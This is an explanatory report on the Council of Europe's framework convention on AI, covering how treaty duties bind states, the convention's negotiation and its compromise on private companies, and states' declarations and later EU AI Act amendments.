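# How treaty drafting compromises shape which AI obligations can be enforced

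## What makes a treaty duty enforceable

A treaty on artificial intelligence is a written agreement in which states accept legal duties over how people build and use AI systems. The main example is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the AI Convention). It opened for signature in September 2024, and only the European Union has ratified it so far. Governments that negotiate such a treaty want different things from it, and they reach agreement by adding exemptions, options and loose wording. These compromises make it harder to hold a state to its promises later. Determining which duties can be enforced requires knowing how a treaty binds states and what it takes to show that a state has broken it.

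The Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a forty-six-member human rights organization separate from the European Union, drafted the AI Convention. Rotenberg (2025), one of the participants, published the text with an introduction in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Under Article 1, the treaty aims to make activities across the life of an AI system "fully consistent" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Chapter I defines an AI system and sets the treaty's scope. Chapter II contains general duties to protect human rights and democratic processes, and Chapter III lists principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy. Chapter IV covers remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, Chapter V covers risk assessment, and Chapter VI covers matters such as public consultation and digital skills. Chapter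 VII creates the Conference of the Parties, where member governments review how they apply the treaty, and requires each Party to set up independent oversight at home. Chapter VIII covers signature, reservations and withdrawal.

### How a treaty comes to bind

Most of the rules on making and applying treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). It defines a treaty as any written agreement between states that international law governs, whether it is called a convention, a charter or a protocol. Some Council of Europe members had still not ratified the Vienna Convention in 1999. Polakiewicz explains in *Treaty-Making in the Council of Europe* that lawyers nonetheless treat many of its rules as customary law, which develops from settled state practice.

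A treaty goes through four steps before it binds anyone in full.

- Adoption fixes the text. In the Council of Europe this falls to the Committee of Ministers, where every member government has a seat. It needs two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all those entitled to sit. The Committee adopted the AI Convention on 17 May 2024. A government that votes for a text has no duty to ratify it afterwards, and Polakiewicz counts slow ratification among the weaknesses of treaties in general.
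- Signature makes a state a Signatory. The Council of Europe's online treaty glossary describes it as an expression of interest and of an intention to join. A Signatory takes on one thin duty, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention: it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and even that duty ends once it makes clear that it will not join.
- Ratification is the definitive consent. The state deposits a document with the treaty's keeper, who for the AI Convention is the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Acceptance, approval and accession are other names for the same kind of act. A state or organisation that has ratified is a Party.
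- Entry into force comes when the treaty's own condition is met, which for the AI Convention means five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

Once a treaty is in force, each Party must perform it in good faith and, under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, cannot use its own national law as an excuse for failing to do so.

Nearly every duty in the AI Convention begins with the words "Each Party shall", and a company that trains or sells AI models cannot be a Party, so these duties bind governments. Unlike EU institutions, the Council of Europe cannot pass law that takes direct effect inside its member states, as Polakiewicz stresses, and its treaties have no effect there until they are adopted or transformed into domestic law. Some constitutions let judges apply a clear treaty provision directly, but even then the judges' power to do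 so comes from national law.

The state has a duty to the other Parties to pass a law, and the company has a separate duty to its own regulator to obey it. If parliament never passes the law, the company has done nothing illegal and the other Parties can complain only about the state. If parliament does pass it and the company ignores it, whether the state has broken the treaty depends on the treaty's wording. A state that promised to "adopt measures" may already have done all it promised, while a state that promised to "ensure" a result may not have.

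States can also adjust what they accept through reservations and declarations. A reservation excludes or changes the effect of a provision for the state that makes it. Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot make a reservation that the treaty forbids or that conflicts with the treaty's object and purpose, and a state that has excluded a duty cannot demand that duty from the others. A declaration explains how a state will apply a provision, or which permitted option it takes. If it reduces a duty, it is legally a reservation, whatever the state calls it. The AI Convention allows only one reservation, for federal states, but calls for every state to declare how it will deal with private companies.

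A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general principles and leaves the details to national law or later treaties. The preamble of the AI Convention refers to its "framework character" and allows for further instruments on specific issues. The usual instrument is a protocol, a further treaty attached to the first. SPREP (2025), the Pacific islands' regional environment organisation, describes an optional protocol as independent of its parent treaty and subject to its own ratification. Some Parties can therefore take on more obligations than others, and a state that does not join the protocol has no obligations under it.

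### Hard and soft law

Treaties that are in force can differ greatly in how enforceable their duties are. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures the difference along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds a state, so that its conduct falls under the procedures and arguments of international law. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how far states have authorised a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply the rule. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. "Hard" law is high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation, and "soft" law covers the many weaker combinations.

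Scholars have not agreed on a definition of "soft" law, as Guzman and Meyer (2010) observe in *International Soft Law*. Many writers use the term only for commitments with no legal force, but in the wider usage of Abbott and colleagues, a fully binding treaty can be soft.

| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Examples from Abbott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property; European Convention on Human Rights |
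| High | Low | High | Early European competition rules |
| High | High | Low | US–Soviet arms control treaties; Montreal Protocol on ozone |
| High | Low | Low | Vienna Ozone Convention; Council of Europe convention on national minorities |
| Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act of 1975 |

The 1995 national minorities treaty is an earlier framework convention by the organisation that made the AI Convention. It binds its Parties in loose language, and the Committee of Ministers kept responsibility for monitoring, assisted by an advisory committee. States can add precise rules to a loose treaty later, as they did for ozone, where they agreed a binding but vague convention in 1985 and added the precise Montreal Protocol two years later. Abbott and colleagues point out that legalization does not always increase, since the whaling regime stayed about as legalized as it was, and legalization in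 monetary affairs seems to have declined when states gave up fixed exchange rates.

Wording can weaken an obligation even in a binding treaty. The UN climate convention requires action on emissions, but only after each state has considered its own development priorities and circumstances. Members of the International Monetary Fund need only "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies.

A vague treaty duty is hardest to enforce when no one outside the state has the power to interpret it. A standard, such as "do not drive recklessly," is vaguer than a rule, such as "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour." Standards work well in national law because courts decide afterwards what counted as reckless. In the same way, judges and officials gradually turned a few general phrases in the European competition rules into a detailed body of law. Most international duties have no such court, so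 the states bound by a vague duty interpret it themselves, and no legislature can overturn a self-serving reading.

A precise rule does not always constrain behavior more than a vague one. A driver who normally does 50 may slow down when told to "drive slowly" but not when given a limit of 55. Abbott and colleagues also do not think harder law is inherently better. Softer forms are easier to agree on, require states to give up less sovereignty, and leave room to learn when nobody knows how a problem will develop, as with AI.

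### Five questions to put to a duty

The three dimensions describe a rule and its institutions. By design, they leave out how demanding the rule is and whether states obey it, and they include monitoring only as one item under delegation. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2017) distinguishes whether an agreement is binding, how much change it demands, and whether it sets up institutions to monitor and sanction. Guzman finds it puzzling how often states leave out dispute settlement or monitoring, since each omission makes their promises less credible in a system that already has few means of enforcement. Adding these points to the three dimensions gives five questions that apply to any treaty duty.

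1. Whom does it bind? This means the Parties, less any reservations, and companies only where a national law passes the duty on.
2. To what conduct? The wording should let a reader name something a state could do, or fail to do, that would break it.
3. Can outsiders detect a breach? Outsiders may be other Parties, inspectors, or the people affected.
4. Who decides whether there was one? It may be a court, a committee, the Parties together, or the accused state.
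5. What follows?

If a treaty does not say what happens after a breach, general international law supplies default rules, which Abbott and colleagues summarise. Only a state injured by the breach may complain, and it must first go through the courts of the state that committed the breach. It can then use diplomacy and any formal procedure the other state has accepted. The state in breach owes reparation, which means restoring the earlier situation if possible and otherwise paying money or apologising. Because reparation is hard to obtain, the law also allows proportionate self-help, such as withdrawing trade concessions or suspending aid.

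That default suits AI much less well than it suits trade, where a forbidden tariff hurts exporters in a particular country. A state that fails to control AI systems mostly harms its own residents or adds a little risk for everyone, so it is hard to say which other state has been injured. The International Court of Justice has since let states with no injury of their own sue under the conventions against torture and genocide, but both treaties had already given the court jurisdiction.

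### Two invented duties

A treaty on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, might require its Parties to "report every training run above a stated size within 30 days". A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and its size is usually measured in arithmetic operations.

The duty binds the Parties, and each would need a national law to get the figures from its developers. The required conduct is clear, although lawyers could still dispute when the 30 days start or whether two linked computations count as one run, and a developer might stop just short of the threshold. These problems are narrow, and a filing on day 45 is plainly late.

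A failure to report a training run is harder to detect than the wording suggests. Another Party would need separate evidence that the run took place, perhaps a data centre's electricity use or an employee's disclosure. The sentence also doesn't say who decides whether a Party is in breach. Unless the treaty gives someone that role, the Parties have to resolve the dispute among themselves, and the state in breach owes reparation for an omission that has caused no measurable financial loss. Real consequences would have to come from other clauses, such as one that requires every Party to fine developers who do not report.

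A duty to "promote safe AI" binds the same states with the same legal force as a more specific duty in the same treaty. But a research grant would satisfy it, and arguably so would a conference speech. It is hard to describe a breach other than a government doing nothing at all. Even inspectors with access to every laboratory would not help, because they would have nothing specific to look for. Each Party would judge its own performance and presumably find that it had complied.

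If the treaty gave judges binding power over the duty to "promote safe AI" and left the reporting duty to the Parties, the vague duty might in time become more enforceable than the reporting duty, as happened with European competition law. Abbott and colleagues rank a vague rule with a strong interpreter close to fully hard law, and above a precise rule with no such interpreter. Governments know this, so they resist combining vague rules with strong courts. When states negotiated the International Criminal Court in Rome in 1998, the United States pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each crime to avoid giving the court broad authority.

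### The Explanatory Report

When no court has the final say on a treaty, its enforceability depends heavily on what else a government can cite for its reading of a clause. For the AI Convention, the obvious source is the Explanatory Report, a commentary on the articles that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty. The report includes the disclaimer that it "does not constitute an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of the text, though it may help readers understand it. This language is standard in the organisation's treaties because, according to Polakiewicz, only the Parties to a treaty have the right to interpret it authoritatively.

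The Report still has legal weight. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 32 lets them use supplementary material, such as the preparatory work, to confirm that meaning or to settle it where the text is ambiguous. Since the same committee normally negotiates a treaty and its explanatory report together, Polakiewicz counts the report as at least supplementary material. Some lawyers go further and treat certain reports as part of the treaty's context. They cite a 1994 protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, whose report describes a "judge rapporteur" that the protocol never mentions. In 1991 a Council of Europe working group took a middle position, saying that the explanatory report to the organisation's convention against torture was "of great value" for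 interpretation but not equal to the text.

The question matters in practice for the AI Convention because several passages of the Report lighten the duties. For example, the phrase "adopt or maintain measures" recurs throughout the treaty. According to the Report, existing law may be enough to satisfy it, and the measures may include guidance, circulars and other steps with no legal force. A court would not have to accept that reading, but a government could support it by citing the Report, which was drawn up with the treaty. The Report would carry more weight where the disputed article is vaguer.

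## How the Council of Europe negotiated its AI convention

The Council of Europe adopted its AI Convention about five years after first deciding to study the subject. A preparatory committee worked from 2019 to 2021, and the Committee on Artificial Intelligence then negotiated the text from 2022 to March 2024. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructed the bargaining from seven interviews, including some with a European Commission official, a government delegate, a civil society observer and a company representative. Governments kept the records of their drafting sessions closed, so much of what outsiders know about who wanted what comes from recollections like these and from leaks to the press.

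| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | Committee of Ministers sets up the preparatory committee |
| December 2020 | Preparatory committee adopts its feasibility study |
| March–May 2021 | Public consultation draws 260 responses |
| December 2021 | Preparatory committee issues an outline of possible treaty elements |
| April 2022 | Negotiating committee holds its first plenary |
| June 2022 | Committee of Ministers instructs it to negotiate a binding treaty |
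| November 2022 | EU governments authorise the Commission to negotiate for them |
| February 2023 | Committee publishes a revised "zero draft" |
| July 2023 | Committee publishes a consolidated working draft |
| December 2023 | Another draft appears, with rival options still in brackets |
| 14 March 2024 | Committee agrees the final text |
| 17 May 2024 | Committee of Ministers adopts it |
| September 2024 | The treaty opens for signature |

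### The feasibility study

Member governments made the decisions in the preparatory committee. Observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan could speak and submit papers, as could companies, academics and civil society groups. According to the Council of Europe, more than 200 people attended the online meeting in December 2020 at which the committee adopted its study.

The Council of Europe study compared several routes. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would have affirmed rights most strongly, but it was poorly suited to detailed requirements and would have added cases to an overburdened court. Amending older treaties, such as the one on data protection, would have reused their supervisory networks, but each of them covers only part of the field. A new treaty could be either a convention, which typically creates rights that people can invoke, or a framework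 convention, under which national legislatures have to act first.

The committee argued against detailed rules because it might be too early to write them for AI, states might refuse to sign or apply a rigid text, and rigid rules could hold back useful research and products if many states accepted them. The same passage includes the counterargument that concrete rules would give governments and companies legal certainty and strongly protect individuals.

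Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, presents the three reasons as the advantages of a framework convention, and Hoxtell reads the study as a case for one. The committee itself left both options open, recommending "a convention or framework convention" combined with further instruments for particular sectors. It also warned that without support from outsiders such as the observer states, a treaty could split international rules on AI further. The committee was therefore considering the treaty's reach beyond Europe well before negotiations began.

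### The European Commission's wait for a mandate

The negotiating committee had the same basic structure, in which the 46 member states could vote and observers could not. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss diplomat and deputy director of his country's communications office, chaired it. The committee could make little progress in its first year because the European Union was not ready.

The EU was still writing its AI Act, a regulation that sets duties for public bodies and companies according to the risk of each use. A treaty finished first might have contradicted it. The Commission wanted to negotiate for all 27 EU states but had no mandate. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the Commission wrote to EU governments in August 2022, telling them not to engage further in the talks. Hoxtell's interviewees confirm that Commission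 officials deliberately slowed the talks. The Commission received its mandate in November, on the ground that a treaty might affect common EU rules.

Serious talks began in spring 2023. Schneider, in an essay for Chatham House, counted 19 months of intense negotiation, but the largest bloc of voters held back for the first few, so the hard bargaining took about a year. Negotiators also had a deadline, because European heads of government, meeting in Reykjavik in 2023, had committed to finishing the treaty "as a priority", as quoted by the Council of Europe.

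### What each side could afford

EU governments had little to lose from a weak treaty. The AI Act would bind them whatever the treaty said, and complying with the Act would satisfy the treaty. Hoxtell found that this knowledge guided the EU's whole negotiating position. Eight member states, including Germany, France and Spain, joined the Commission in putting wide participation ahead of an ambitious text. The Commission did push for provisions such as duties proportionate to risk and notice to people dealing with a machine, and it wanted the treaty to cover companies. But it could concede these points without weakening any EU rule.

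In the United States, by contrast, Congress had passed no general AI law, and the Biden administration could act only within existing statutes, mostly by giving instructions to federal agencies. Its negotiators could make commitments about the government's own use of AI and about government contractors, but they could not promise that Congress would regulate companies. They therefore favoured high-level principles and a treaty limited to public bodies. The administration still wanted a treaty, which it saw as a way for democracies to agree on how states should use AI and as a tool in its rivalry with China.

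Other governments were in a similar position to the Americans. Delegates discussed this at a European internet governance forum a month after the convention was adopted, and EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024) includes a machine-made transcript. David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, recalled a British colleague's remark that treaties normally raise existing national laws to a higher level, but most countries had no AI law to start from. Mario Hernández Ramos, who led Spain's delegation, said that many governments opposed accepting an international rule before they had a national one. Spain had wanted a specific bill of rights for AI but gave it up because those governments would only stay in if the convention was limited to general principles.

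The EU did not win every point in the negotiations, although it had more formal power than the United States. The Committee of Ministers adopts a treaty by two thirds of the votes cast, and EU members hold 27 of its 46 seats, so they could have blocked any text by voting together. The United States had no vote. But most AI systems come from outside the EU, as Schneider pointed out at the forum, and a treaty without the country that builds many of the leading systems would have looked parochial. In Swissinfo's *AI regulation*, an article from early 2024, he said that Europe would otherwise remain a "closed club".

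At the plenary of 23–26 January 2024, the talks stalled over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if it did, according to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), by the American law firm Akin Gump. Of the five, only the United Kingdom is a member of the Council of Europe. The final text lets each state choose how it deals with companies. In turn, the United States gave way on national security, which it had wanted the treaty to cover and the EU had insisted on leaving out, so the two strongest participants each got the exemption that mattered most at home.

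Some participants thought the process favoured the United States. Swissinfo cites a Euractiv report in which unnamed sources accused the chair and the secretariat of pushing American arguments. Schneider, the chair, called this unfair and said that all sides accused him of neglecting their position. Outsiders cannot tell whether the accusation is true, and the threats not to sign would explain the result even if the chair was impartial.

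### The closed drafting group

Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, academia and industry took part as observers. They could attend the plenaries but not the drafting group, where governments wrote the text. Only potential signatories could join that group, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*. Euractiv's sources, quoted by Statewatch, said that the United States had asked for this arrangement to keep countries' positions from becoming public, and that the secretariat recorded the proposal in the minutes as if the committee had agreed to it. Hoxtell reports that the European Commission at first preferred an open process but gave way when some EU states sided with the United States and the United Kingdom.

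In *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes objected that civil society had attended every meeting of the preparatory committee and had been welcome in the negotiations to modernise the data protection convention. They also noted that, because the talks were tied to the AI Act, many delegates now came from economic ministries and had little background in human rights.

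Governments told Hoxtell that they closed the group because positions had been leaking and officials expected to speak more frankly and work faster alone. In the Chatham House essay, Schneider also argued that only potential Parties should draft the treaty, because only states would have to get it through their parliaments. He wrote that all observers could comment on the text before and after every drafting meeting. Hoxtell's interviewees do not contradict this, but they say observers commented in a hurry and could not share the drafts' supporting documents with their own members. Some observer groups repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure governments had registered them.

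The observers did win some changes. Hoxtell credits civil society with winning the Article 16 duty to assess how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Their other gains were mostly in the Explanatory Report, including language on environmental assessments. By early 2024 the draft treaty had lost its provisions on protecting health and the environment, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*. A point moved from the treaty to the Explanatory Report can still influence how a judge reads an article, but it is no longer binding.

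Companies and business groups, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Telefónica and the International Chamber of Commerce, asked for a narrow definition of AI and consistency with existing frameworks, but otherwise said little. American firms expected no new rules from the treaty, and firms in the EU would fall under the AI Act anyway. Industry attendance at the plenaries fell considerably after the committee released its working draft in July 2023. Hoxtell takes this as a sign that companies had stopped worrying about the text, which is plausible, but businesses still cared about the outcome. In January 2024, when it was still undecided how the treaty would apply to companies, American business groups wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken to oppose binding standards for private industry. The United States sat in the drafting group, so lobbying its government was probably a better use of their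 time than attending plenaries.

Closed drafting also affects how the treaty can be enforced, because it left interpreters little public preparatory work to consult. Stoyanova counts four published drafts and ten plenaries whose published records give no insight into the positions of individual states. The drafts do show where governments disagreed. In the December 2023 draft, for example, a preamble paragraph on the Parties' basic commitment to human rights still has an Option A and an Option B. But the drafts don't show which government objected to a dropped option, or why. The main leaked record of governments' positions is a set of comments from September 2022, which Statewatch published. Judges trying to establish what governments meant by a loose phrase will therefore rely heavily on the Explanatory Report.

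### Depth against breadth

Hoxtell describes the central tension of the talks as one between depth, meaning how precise and prescriptive the treaty is, and breadth, meaning how many states are willing to join it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, instead use "depth" to mean how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

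Some scholars had found that states mostly obey their treaties even with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. States often write treaties that require little more than they would do anyway, so a high rate of compliance may show only that the treaties were easy to obey.

By this definition, the same treaty has a different depth for each state. The AI Convention is shallow for EU members because the AI Act already requires more of them, and a much stricter convention would have been nearly as shallow for them. A duty to regulate companies would have been very deep for the United States. The governments that could most easily have accepted a stricter convention were also those whose conduct it would have changed least.

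By this argument, a future report of excellent compliance from the Conference of the Parties would be weak evidence of success unless someone could name a law or practice that a Party changed because of the treaty.

Koremenos (2001) takes a more favourable view of flexibility. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* presents a formal model of states that want an agreement but do not know how its gains will be divided. They can still make a credible promise if they can renegotiate after learning from experience. The greater the uncertainty, the more they should want an agreement of limited duration with renegotiation built in. Random variation in outcomes weakens the case for such an agreement because it makes it harder to learn how the agreement is performing.

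Koremenos's model supports flexibility in which states accept a definite duty for a fixed period and then revise it. AI seems to suit this model, since no government in 2023 could know who would gain from regulating it. But the AI Convention has no expiry date that would force its Parties to renegotiate. Its flexibility lies mostly in general wording and permitted choices, which loosen the duty from the first day. A rejected proposal on private companies was closer to her model. Swissinfo reported that it would have let states exempt companies only temporarily, with a review after a few years.

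### What the concessions bought

The concessions succeeded in attracting signatories. By September 2025 the treaty had 17, including the EU and, from outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. All five governments that had threatened in January 2024 to stay away signed.

In June 2025, as Hoxtell records, the European Commission proposed that the EU ratify the convention, but the EU had argued against the main concession and already had a stricter law of its own. No state had ratified it when Stoyanova wrote in 2025, so none of the governments that demanded looser terms had yet accepted them as binding.

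Ratification is least likely for the United States, whose signature counted most in the talks. An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty of this kind, and the negotiators had good reason to doubt that they would ever get it. In March 2024, before the final text was public, Lamont (2024) wrote in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* that it was difficult to see the Senate accepting any major new human rights treaty. President Trump has since rescinded the Biden order on AI that made the treaty easy for Washington to sign. Hoxtell (2025), in *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, considers ratification under the Trump administration highly unlikely and warns that other states may follow Washington in avoiding the treaty. Unless it ratifies, the United States remains at most a Signatory.

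A stricter treaty might not have achieved much more. EU residents have the AI Act either way. Americans, Canadians and Japanese would probably have had no treaty, if their governments meant what they said in January 2024. The people who lost protection would be those in non-EU countries that would also have joined a stricter treaty. Ukraine and Moldova are possible examples, but nobody knows what they would have done, and Switzerland, also outside the EU, backed the looser option on companies. A further harm, which is harder to measure, is that states elsewhere that want a model for their own laws now have a looser one to copy.

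### The negotiators' defence

Schneider's case does not depend on American ratification. Early in 2024 he told Swissinfo that he did not know whether the United States would sign, but that its involvement in the talks mattered to other countries. In the Chatham House essay he argued that Europe could not export a system built around the European Convention on Human Rights and its court, and that more countries would be able and willing to join a more flexible treaty. He compared AI to engines, which no single law governs. Countries regulate cars, aircraft and fuel separately and change those rules as they learn, and he expected them to develop detailed national AI rules under the treaty's principles in the same way.

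Critics dispute that the committee had to seek such broad support. Swissinfo pointed out that the committee's terms of reference called for a global view of the subject and inclusive consultation, but did not ask for as many signatures as possible. Schneider answered that a global approach was part of his mandate and that the negotiating governments wanted it. The feasibility study partly supports him, since it had already raised the need for support from outside Europe, but it did not address how much protection was worth giving up to get that support.

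Fairchild defended the treaty more bluntly at the EuroDIG forum. He said that getting a treaty sometimes matters more than getting the language right, that a "half loaf is better than no loaf", and that the Parties could improve the treaty later with protocols. He added that other international texts on AI, including those at the United Nations, do not bind states. His argument is strong if the alternative was no treaty, as the stalemate of January 2024 suggests it was for several governments. His point about protocols is weaker, because the governments that resisted stricter duties in 2024 could decline to join one.

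Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz asked the panel what a binding treaty adds if states may implement it through company self-regulation. Fairchild replied that a partial agreement was better than none. Hernández Ramos agreed, and said the remaining problem was having to trust countries outside the EU to regulate. He gave a better answer later in the session, when discussing disinformation. A legislature may struggle to define disinformation in advance, he said, but a judge with binding general principles to work with can recognise it in a particular case. This requires a court with the power to hear the case. Council of Europe members are subject to the European Court of Human Rights, which can draw on the organisation's other treaties when it interprets individual rights. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay, the signatories that the flexible wording was meant to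 bring in, are outside its jurisdiction.

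## Private companies: the choice left to each state

Article 3(1) of the AI Convention contains the compromise on companies that kept the United States and its allies in the talks. Under point (a), each Party applies the whole treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Under point (b), each Party must "address" the risks from other companies' AI systems. It must also declare whether it will apply the treaty's main duties (Chapters II to VI) to those companies or take "other appropriate measures" instead.

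Every Party must address risks from private companies' use of AI, whatever it declares, but it can choose whether to apply Chapters II to VI to those companies. Commentators usually call this arrangement an opt-in, but the term is accurate only for those chapters.

### How the clause took shape

The United States proposed the opt-in model early. EURACTIV's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) quoted an American proposal to apply the treaty only to AI systems used by or for the state, and to let each government declare that it would cover companies too. Treaty duties usually apply unless a state excludes them. Under the American proposal, a government could leave its companies out without having to announce publicly that it was exempting them from a human rights treaty.

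By December 2023 the published Council of Europe draft had three rival versions of the clause in brackets, and more followed.

| Version | The state and its contractors | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| US proposal, 2023 | Covered | Outside, unless a state declares otherwise |
| Option A, December 2023 | Covered | Covered on the same terms |
| Option B, December 2023 | Covered | Each Party "undertakes to take appropriate steps" |
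| Option C, December 2023 | Covered, with legislation if needed | Covered, but each Party addresses risks "progressively" |
| Opt-out proposals, early 2024 | Covered | Covered, unless a state excludes them |
| Final text, March 2024 | Covered | Each Party must "address" risks and declare how |

The final text uses the structure of Option B and the verb of Option C, but omits "progressively". The omission slightly favours enforcement, because in human rights treaties the word normally means that a state may move towards a goal as its resources allow, and a Party to the AI Convention cannot rely on it to excuse slow progress.

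The last steps of the negotiation took place behind closed doors. Þórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, attended several plenaries and reported to the Assembly on the result. Her report, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2024), says that the opt-out clauses first appeared in the version that delegates received before the final plenary. One clause allowed a state to exclude companies only under strict conditions, and still required it to take steps against the risks. The EU proposed that exemptions be only temporary, according to the National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* (2024). The drafting group then replaced all of this with the present text, which the plenary had no time to discuss properly. Ævarsdóttir calls the outcome an "à la carte" system.

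Hoxtell reports that the European Commission did win one point, the compulsory declaration. Governments must now declare how they will treat private companies, but they can say that they are taking "other appropriate measures" rather than that they have exempted their companies. Hoxtell thinks this wording allowed Washington to sign.

The default still follows the American model. If a state ratified without filing a declaration, it would breach its duty to file one, but Chapters II to VI would not apply to its companies, because only a declaration can extend them. Under an opt-out, those chapters would have applied to all its companies unless it declared otherwise.

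### Companies that act for the state

Point (a) covers more of the private sector than its wording suggests. The Explanatory Report defines a public authority as any public-law body at any level, from a municipality to a supranational organisation, plus any private person who exercises official powers. Point (a) also covers firms that provide public services or work under a government contract, as well as public procurement.

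A firm that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending for a prison service therefore falls under the whole treaty. If it sells similar software to a private employer for screening job applicants, that activity falls under point (b). The rules that apply depend on the customer, so two people can have different protection against much the same product.

General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. A company that trains a model for the open market is not acting for any government, even if a ministry later buys access. The ministry's use is covered, and it could write safeguards into the contract. The training and any sales to private customers would probably fall under point (b).

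### What "address" could require

Babická and Giacomin, who work at the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, object in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that neither the treaty nor the Explanatory Report clarifies what "other appropriate measures" are. They are right that there is no minimum, but the Explanatory Report gives some guidance on content. Addressing a risk means more than acknowledging it, so a Party must take measures and co-operate with the other Parties. As in other parts of the treaty, existing law can be enough, and so can "administrative and voluntary measures". Elsewhere, the Report lists industry agreements that support self-regulation among the possible measures.

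Under this reading, a Party that did nothing would be in breach, and so would one that repealed its only rules on private AI without replacing them. A Party that helped its companies write a code of conduct would have a defence.

The treaty can also be read more strictly. A Party must address the risks "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the treaty, which Article 1 sets out. That article requires measures to match the severity and probability of the harm, and the Explanatory Report says that each Party should start by assessing the risks. If a government knew that recruitment software was rejecting women in large numbers, and its only measure was a code that most vendors ignored, it would struggle to show that the measure matched the harm. But the Report also leaves each Party to balance the competing interests in light of its own regulatory framework and "national agenda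 for artificial intelligence". A government accused under the stricter reading would cite that passage, and no court has the final say on the treaty.

The procedural parts of the duty are the easiest to enforce. Anyone can look up whether a Party has filed a declaration. Each Party must also cover its measures on companies in its periodic report to the Conference of the Parties. These requirements are much closer to the invented duty to report training runs within 30 days than to the duty to "promote safe AI".

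Members of the Council of Europe also have minimum obligations from outside the treaty, because the European Court of Human Rights has held that states must protect people against abuses by private actors. The Explanatory Report adds that no Party may use point (b) to limit its existing human rights obligations.

### Three declarations

By October 2026 the Council of Europe treaty had 21 signatories, and three of them had filed a declaration on companies. The other 18 did not have to file one yet, because a state may wait until it ratifies. Those 18 include all five governments that had threatened not to sign.

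The example of a bank that uses AI to refuse loans shows how the three differ. The Explanatory Report mentions decisions on creditworthiness as a use of AI that can harm people's rights.

When Norway signed in September 2024, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, without qualification. If it ratifies on those terms, another Party could ask which Norwegian law gives the rejected applicant an effective remedy under Article 14, and which law makes the bank assess its system's risks under Article 16. Norway could not reply that banks are outside the treaty, but it could point to laws it already has, because the chapters mostly let a Party "adopt or maintain" measures. The declaration therefore commits Norway to no more than those articles require.

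Ukraine declared in May 2025 that it would take other appropriate measures. The declaration names no law, regulator or programme, and otherwise repeats the treaty. Another Party could ask what Ukraine does about AI in private lending, and a voluntary code for banks would count as an answer. That Party might also complain that Ukraine has not specified "how it intends to implement" the duty, as Article 3 requires. The complaint would probably fail, because the Explanatory Report treats the choice between the two routes as what a Party must declare.

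Neither country has ratified, so for now these are statements of intent.

When it ratified on 15 May 2026, the EU filed a declaration that it will apply Chapters II to VI to companies "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and that other EU law may contribute. The national governments approved ratification in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which makes the EU the only Party on behalf of its 27 member states. France or Hungary therefore cannot choose the lighter route, and another Party with a complaint about a French bank's system would have to raise it with the EU.

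Another Party could hold the EU to more than it could hold Ukraine to, because the EU chose the same route as Norway and named an actual statute. But the EU's declaration is narrower than Norway's in one respect. It covers companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, while the Explanatory Report lists eight stages in a system's life, starting with planning and design. A firm that builds a system in the EU only for customers abroad is not clearly included, though the basic duty to address risks would still cover it.

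### When the AI Act changes

The EU amended the AI Act ten weeks after it ratified the treaty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its largest change delays the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and documentation. For systems used in areas like hiring and credit scoring, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

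Whether the treaty duty changes when the Act changes depends on what the EU promised. On a narrow reading, "through the implementation of" the AI Act means the EU promised only what the Act contains at any given time. The duty would then shrink whenever EU legislators cut requirements from the Act, and another Party could never prove a breach by pointing to an amendment.

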